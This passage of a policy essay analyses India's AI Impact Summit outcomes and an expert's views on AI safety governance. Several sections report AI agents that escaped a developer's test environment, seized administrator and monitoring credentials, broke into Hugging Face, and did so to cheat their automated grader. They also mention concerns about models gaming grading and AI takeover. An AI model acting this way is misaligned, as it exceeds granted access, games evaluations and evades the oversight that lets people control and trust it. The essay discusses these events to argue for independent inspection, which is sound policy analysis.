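India chaired each of the India AI Impact Summit's seven working groups alongside foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Ravindran's co-chairs on the Safe and Trusted AI group were Ambassador Garcia of Brazil and Yoichi Iida of Japan. He told Singh that the three never disagreed about the substance of the documents, only about mechanisms and wording, and that both co-chairs shared his view that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI. Given that shared view, none of the three was likely to press for binding rules.

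Only countries and international organisations were members of the working group. Ravindran interrupted Singh to stress that no companies belonged to it, and he later said that AI companies did not create its guidance note. However, the provisional panels for the December conclave, an official event of the group, included people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Ravindran also said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA supported the idea of the Commons.

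The Trusted AI Commons is a planned shared repository of benchmarks, test protocols and good practice. Its working title at the December conclave was "AI Safety Commons", but by the February summit the word "safety" had been dropped, as it had from the name of the institutes' network. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, explains the design. The repository is to be open and federated, which normally means that contributors keep their own collections and a common catalogue links them. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and contributors take part voluntarily. Each country can adapt the material to its own laws.

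The commentary's example is a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to check a system for fairness before buying it. An Indian test for caste bias would be of little use there, but testers could reuse its method. In Nigeria, for example, they could change the surname on a loan request to signal an ethnic group. The government would then need the authority and the will to reject a system that failed. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* argues more generally that narrow technical tools are not enough without social, institutional and legal reform.

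Ravindran told Singh that nobody has promised enough money for the Commons to develop tests itself. For now it will only collect other people's work and make it more visible, and he hopes that research funding will follow once users see which tests are missing. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that already runs a broader collection, has agreed to highlight the Commons' resources. This should help people find them, but it also raises the question of whether a separate repository is necessary. Ravindran's answer, which is probably the best one, is that the OECD's work does not focus on the Global South.

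By June 2026 the Commons consisted of a framework document and some resources that the organisers had begun to gather. Ravindran expected an announcement "soon". IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit results, includes the framework, which is only a plan for a repository. The summit declaration adds little backing. It describes the Commons as voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments only "take note" of two similar initiatives. One of them, the confusingly named Global AI Impact Commons, comes from another working group and collects examples of successful AI projects.

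### The guidance note and the case against prescribing rules

The working group's other product, the guidance note on AI governance, lists issues that any national AI policy should address. Ravindran told Singh that it is not a framework, a policy document, or something a country could simply roll out. It covers both regulation and what he calls enablement, such as training people and providing computing power. The first draft borrowed principles from India's governance guidelines, which he regards as one example of how a country might turn the note into national policy.

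Singh says 22 countries endorsed the note, and CPPR says 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the Commons. The same governments may have endorsed both, or someone may have confused two documents. That would be easy to do because 22 countries also signed the summit's charter on spreading access to AI. CPPR's list includes Brazil, Nigeria and at least five members of the institutes' network, among them Britain and Japan. The United States did not endorse the Commons.

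Ravindran said the group kept the note so general partly because almost none of the countries that supported it would have done so if it had been prescriptive. The more important reason, in his view, was that prescription doesn't work at the global level because every country has its own concerns.

The second reason is stronger. It follows from his argument for local tests, since a single global list of protected groups would serve some countries badly. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. A common rule could require governments, including those of India, Brazil and Japan, to publish how they tested a system before buying it, and still let each decide what counts as unfair. The institutes' network already does something similar when it gives specific advice on methods to evaluators in countries with very different laws.

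Ravindran is probably against uniform policy but not uniform measurement, although he did not draw the distinction himself. In the same interview he praised MLCommons, an organisation funded by leading AI companies that maintains shared tests, and compared it to engineering bodies that build "common standards to which everyone can be held".

His first reason partly weakens his case, because if most of the countries would have refused a note that required something of them, their endorsement of this one is weak evidence that they will do anything. A government whose AI strategy already has chapters on skills and data centres could endorse the note, point to those chapters and carry on as before, and nobody could show that it had broken a promise. CPPR makes the same complaint about the whole summit, where the declaration, the Commons and the companies' commitments were all voluntary. The South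 Centre wants governments to move from declarations of intent to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", and the note, as Ravindran describes it, is none of these.

The note can still be useful even if it does not change what governments with an existing policy do. It could help an official drafting a small ministry's first AI policy remember to include incident reporting, and a list from 22 countries is a good argument to take to a finance minister. The endorsers could also make the note easier to check, without prescribing anything, if each reported after a year which of the issues its policy covers and how much money it has set aside for them.

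Ravindran thinks the New Delhi summit made a good start, with initiatives people could use and not just declarations. He said he hoped the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, would keep the focus on the Global South, produce more actionable outcomes and bring a broader commitment of resources. He agrees with the critics about financing but has not joined those who want binding rules.

### The Global South research network

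Ravindran calls the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI an "unofficial" result of the summit. Its five founding partners are his centre, Digital Futures Lab in India, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. The network also changed its name; the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data listed the launch under "AI Safety and Evaluation". No government backs the network, although Ravindran says it has the IndiaAI Mission's blessing. He sits on its scientific council.

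Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that the main reason for the network is that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and in the meantime civil society groups can find problems that laboratory tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi. A pregnant woman whose waters have broken needs to get to a clinic, but the local phrase for this literally means that she has thrown away water. A health chatbot that relies on a literal English translation could miss the emergency, and an evaluator in London would be unlikely to think of testing for this.

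The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments buying AI
- better evaluation methods, applied to effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers

Thigo suggested at the launch that the network also publish a Global South AI safety report, and the network took up the idea within about three months. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), the first edition should appear before the Swiss summit. The network has also urged the United Nations to support independent evaluation, so that governments don't have to rely on what companies report about themselves.

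This network is easier to join than the network of state institutes and closer to the people who use AI in poor countries, but it is much weaker. The British institute has government funding, technical staff and access to some models before release, though that access depends on companies' goodwill. A research network can publish a finding about a maternity chatbot, but it can't make a health ministry act on it. The guidelines for government buyers are the most promising way to address this, because a ministry that adopts them would have a reason to ask for the network's tests.

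Poor countries may not be able to copy the British model. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi compared institutes in 11 jurisdictions and concluded that countries in the Global South may not be able to fully replicate their experience, partly because they have limited resources. A research network is cheaper than the British model, and without one many countries would probably do no testing at all.

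Ravindran's main worry at the launch was that there were already too many such networks. He mentioned one in Africa, one in China and one at the United Nations, besides his own, and asked how many of them a donor like the Gates Foundation would want to fund. He proposed that the networks coordinate and choose problems that can be solved only across borders, rather than solve a local problem and then repeat the work in a second country. Phone fraud with cloned voices would qualify if the callers and victims are in different countries. The network's own programme only partly meets this standard. Its shared database of gender-related harms benefits from each country that contributes, but each country could test its own medical chatbots alone.

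The network also hoped to work with the Indian state. Aneja told the audience that "the Indian AC" would join its steering committee. She almost certainly meant the IndiaAI Safety Institute, since the transcript seems to use "AC" for "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute. Joining the committee would give the institute a role in international cooperation without membership of the state network, but the government would have to set up the institute first.

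## Frontier risks and the case for independent inspection

Ravindran discussed frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, in two 2026 texts that at first seem inconsistent. In June, speaking for himself in his interview with Singh, he argued against starting the Global South's AI debate with existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In September, he and Jayat Joshi called in a newspaper article for independent experts to inspect AI systems, after a group of AI agents had broken out of a leading company's test environment.

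### The argument against opening with existential risk

The June argument has four premises, and Ravindran left the last mostly implicit:

1. AI could greatly improve health care, education and government services in developing countries.
2. People only get these benefits if someone deploys AI, and countries have to work out the safeguards as they deploy it.
3. The extreme risk is remote.
4. Leading with a remote risk would discourage deployment, or distract people from the safeguards it needs.

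He concluded that the February summit was right to discuss AI's impact broadly. He said existential risk is "fine as a topic" for people who don't rely on AI for their most basic services.

Ravindran put the extreme risk at "0.0001 percent", or one in a million. The figure was rhetorical and shouldn't be cited as his estimate, since he gave no method or time period and was imitating someone who opens a conversation badly. But the argument needs the true probability to be very small. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a one-in-a-million chance means 1,400 expected deaths among India's 1.4 billion people, and better clinics could plausibly save far more than that. At 1%, the expected deaths rise to 14 million, and leaving the subject until later would be hard to justify.

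Some prominent researchers think the risk is much higher. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. One expert's judgement doesn't settle the question, but Ravindran offered no direct argument that the risk is remote. The closest he came was saying that AI isn't ready to act independently and may not be in his lifetime. He was talking about jobs, so he probably meant acting reliably enough to replace a person. A system that is too unreliable for that can still be capable of serious harm, such as hacking a clinic.

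The premise about deployment is also incomplete, because safeguards that a country adds when it deploys a model don't address damage the model causes while its developer is still training or testing it. Relying on AI for basic services brings risks as well as benefits, since an attack or a sudden loss of access does more harm to a health system that depends on AI. In *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, Chatterjee (2026) quotes the lawyer Prashant Mali, who says India may not be building frontier models but "can certainly become the victim of one". She argues that safety is part of the infrastructure for using AI at scale, and that neglecting it can hold back adoption.

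A better argument for Ravindran's order of priorities is that India can't do much about the frontier. Analysts cited in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) consider wider adoption and its consequences the more immediate concern for a country that is not yet pushing the frontier. Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) quotes the researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks the rest of the world has little leverage because almost all frontier development happens in the United States, with a little in China. Others want India to seek a role anyway. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, recommended before the summit that developing countries join in evaluating extreme-risk capabilities, including loss of control. Business Standard's column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) appeared under the line that India "cannot be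 a bystander to superintelligence".

Ravindran's argument seems reasonable as advice on how to start a conversation with a health minister, but it is much weaker as a guide to what a government should work on, because a government can work on both. He used similar reasoning when Singh asked him to name a neglected risk. He chose people's emotional dependence on AI, and mentioned a study suggesting that people who discuss a quarrel with a chatbot may become less likely to apologise. He said there are enough researchers to study everything, so work on social risks shouldn't wait until someone has dealt with existential risk. That reasoning also implies that work on existential risk needn't wait until the problems in clinics are solved.

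### Did the summit sideline safety?

Sinha (2026) saw a shift from safety and regulation towards innovation at the Paris summit, and wrote in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that it had "reached its logical conclusion" in New Delhi a year later. Brookings (2026) also saw the agenda move from safety towards diffusion, adoption and development. When Singh asked about this perception, Ravindran replied that more than 60 per cent of the events and discussions had focused on "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters".

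That list is too broad to rebut the criticism. A session on cheaper computing power for startups would count as access, and one on joint research grants as collaboration. Carnegie India's notes to the episode make the claim sound stronger than it was by listing only safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, without access.

The newsletter NanoBits sorted 529 summit sessions by topic, putting 92 (17%) under governance and policy and 124 (23%) under society and social good. Even together, these fall well short of 60 per cent. This suggests that most of the summit was not about safety in the usual sense, but it doesn't refute Ravindran, because the categories differ from his and a session on medical AI could have been largely about safety.

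The official documents are better evidence than a count of sessions. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, points out that the summit declaration did not mention frontier AI or its risks, unlike the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those levels. In New Delhi they promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and contexts.

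Ravindran counts job displacement as a safety issue, and he values the usage data because governments need to know where people use AI to make sensible policy about jobs. That is a good reason to collect the data, but the data won't show whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

The critics, too, can overstate the retreat in New Delhi, which was smaller in practice than on paper. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* quotes an organiser as saying before the summit that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a summit session on frontier capabilities advancing faster than the institutions that govern them, which closed a track on international safety coordination. IAPS also concedes that the Seoul promises had limited effect,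 and that several companies have yet to publish the safety frameworks they pledged.

The summit did address safety, but it moved away from frontier risks. Ravindran more or less agrees. He told Singh that an exclusive focus on safety might have been "a little counterproductive" in the Global South and that he was glad the framing was broader.

### Software flaws, open weights and "two countries"

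One frontier risk Ravindran does take seriously is models that find and exploit software flaws on their own. He compared such developments to black swan events, which people fail to anticipate however much they plan. The automatic transcript garbles the name of the system he named, but it was probably Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and at first made available only to selected organisations.

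He called these models "double-edged swords". A defender who moves faster than the attackers can use the same model to find and patch flaws. He expects disruption until a new equilibrium in which all new code goes through an automated search for vulnerabilities. This is plausible for new code, but old code will take longer, because finding a flaw in a district hospital's records system helps only if someone there can install the fix.

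His remarks on open-weight models are harder to reconcile. In a quick-fire round that allowed no explanations, he called open-source models a "net positive" for safety. Earlier in the interview, he had said it was "even more concerning" that some open-weight models also seemed to have significant hacking abilities, and that such models would make it difficult to control the side effects of frontier AI.

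The two views can be compatible, given India's position. India relies on foreign models to defend its software, and nobody can switch off a model that Indian engineers have already downloaded. But in Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026), Sashikumaar Ganesan of the Indian Institute of Science argues that companies release open-weight models because this improves their own ecosystems, and that they may eventually stop.

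When Singh said that a small number of countries and institutions controlled access to the most capable models, Ravindran cut in with "Two countries. Two countries." He presumably meant the United States and China. He thinks India should try to join them "if at all possible", and not only negotiate for access. India could use its large market as leverage, and he expected governments to negotiate with each other, because companies don't have full authority over access.

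Events that month supported his view of who decides access to these models. The United States imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. According to Lalitagauri Kulkarni's Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), access returned less than two weeks later for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions. An Indian bank that had built its defences on either model would have had to wait.

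Ravindran said he had no good answer on access and was "a little lost" on international relations. Sharing the work is one option between negotiating for access and competing alone. Shaastra reports that BharatGen, a government-funded Indian initiative, has joined a project in which seven countries plan to build frontier models that none could build alone. This would presumably cost India less than a national effort, though India would depend on its partners. Whether it worked alone or with partners, India would be helping to train very capable models, and someone would have to check them.

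### The September 2026 article

*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 20 September 2026) discusses a series of incidents at a leading AI company. The company had trained copies of an unreleased model to work together. During a training run, the copies gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six. Staff noticed only when the copies crashed a server.

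Later, the developer tested the model on nearly 900 security puzzles. The roughly 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages, and about 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Some days later, agents took administrator control of one of the developer's research clusters and obtained the credentials for its security monitoring tool. No human directed any of this. The developer needed about two months and Hugging Face's disclosure to get a full picture.

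Commentators argued over whether the agents had gone rogue or had only done what their training rewarded, but Ravindran and Joshi consider both views limited. By their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how their automated grader worked, so that they could cheat it more convincingly. The testers had turned off the usual safeguards, which is necessary to measure a model's raw abilities, and nothing was left to monitor the agents.

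The two ask why the company ran such a powerful group of agents in an environment too weak to contain it. Part of their answer is that companies raised their capital by promising artificial general intelligence. They compare this to a laboratory that shows it can light a fire and promises to develop a star.

This diagnosis is more useful to a government than the argument about motives, because an inspector can check how well a company contains its agents without settling that argument. The incident is also a clear example of the gaming that worries Christiano.

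The line beneath the headline, which an editor may have written, calls for independent system checks, tiered access rules and mandatory incident reporting. The illustration's caption is in the first person plural and reads more like the authors' own words. It describes India's governance architecture and guidelines as "thoughtfully drawn up" but says the country still needs "experts whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines, so the praise is unsurprising and less telling than the call for experts. The guidelines already include the IndiaAI Safety Institute, so if India still needs these experts, the institute is not providing them.

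Tiered access usually means that providers vet users more carefully for more dangerous capabilities. Anyone might use an ordinary chatbot, for example, while only approved security teams could use a model that finds software flaws. Providers can't enforce such rules on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so anyone who wants both tiered access and open weights has to say which models are too dangerous to release.

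A duty to report incidents would achieve little without better monitoring, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that most of the companies targeted by AI models and agents didn't know their networks had been breached, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026).

### Whether the two texts conflict

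Ravindran's June and September statements on existential risk differ mostly in emphasis. In June he discussed how to open a debate among developing countries, and in September he and Joshi responded to a specific failure. Someone can think extinction very unlikely and still want inspectors, just as people support fire inspections without expecting the whole city to burn down.

Some of Ravindran's June answers point towards inspection. When Singh asked whether the next dollar should go to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), interpretability (understanding how they work inside) or governance, Ravindran chose governance. But he also named "existential risk" and "explainability" as the two most overused terms in AI safety. He recommended the previous edition of the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said he disagreed with many things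 in the current one.

His approach to companies seems to have changed more. In June he said they were not "the big bad wolf", described safety as a joint venture, and explained that the summit had kept their commitments lightweight. The September article traces the danger partly to the companies' funding and calls for mandatory reporting and independent checks. If commercial pressure leads a company to run agents it can't contain, a voluntary promise is unlikely to stop it.

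The incident also weakens the premise about deployment he stated in June, because the damage occurred during training and testing. The summer's events may well have changed his mind, but Joshi could account for some of the difference.

### What inspection would require

The Hindustan Times call, published eleven days after the article, was for an Indian institute that would test models and measure risk. The experts Ravindran and Joshi proposed would also monitor and inspect, which requires much more from an institution.

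Indian inspectors could not have entered the company where the agents escaped. They could realistically check AI systems that Indian banks, hospitals and ministries use, models that Indian developers train, and foreign models that India can download or buy, though even this would be a lot of work.

**Staff.** Reading the agents' 70,000 messages at one a minute would take one person nearly 1,200 hours, or more than half a working year. Inspectors would therefore need software to search the records and enough expertise to know when it had missed something. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the British institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. The British institute has attracted strong researchers despite paying less than companies do. The Indian institute would have far less money and would borrow most of its experts from partner organisations. Those who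 work for AI companies could not credibly inspect their employers' or competitors' products.

**Secure test facilities.** To find out the worst a model can do, an inspector also has to turn off its safeguards, and then faces the same danger the company did. A university team that ran such a test on an ordinary campus network could cause the next incident. India would need isolated computers and monitoring that the agents under test could not access. Until it has them, the institute should probably leave the most dangerous tests to others and concentrate on how systems behave in Indian use.

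The British institute relies on companies to share their models voluntarily, because it has no legal power to compel them. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. If a close ally with an established institute can lose access, India can't count on goodwill. It can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, which is another reason for Ravindran to favour them. For closed models, the government could refuse to buy a system unless the seller let inspectors examine it. This would apply, on a smaller scale, the market leverage he talked about in June.

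In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, calls for a regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay unsafe releases. He specialises in AI testing, so his firm might benefit from such rules. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a system in India causes systemic harm. He would make rules binding now for uses such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

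Mangalwedhe's approach is easier to carry out because India has more control over a lender in Mumbai than over a developer in California. But it would not have caught the summer's incident, and once a system has caused systemic harm, it is too late to prevent that harm. Padmanabhuni's regulator would be better placed to act early if an Indian company began training very capable models.

The institute does not need to hold these powers itself. India's governance guidelines rely largely on existing laws and sectoral regulators, and the Reserve Bank of India has already identified AI as a new kind of operational risk. The Reserve Bank could require a bank to submit an AI agent for inspection by the institute's experts, then order the bank to fix or withdraw it. This would keep the institute close to the advisory role Ravindran described in 2024 and still give its findings some force. It would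 also let the government begin with banking, without waiting for the AI law it has been slow to propose.
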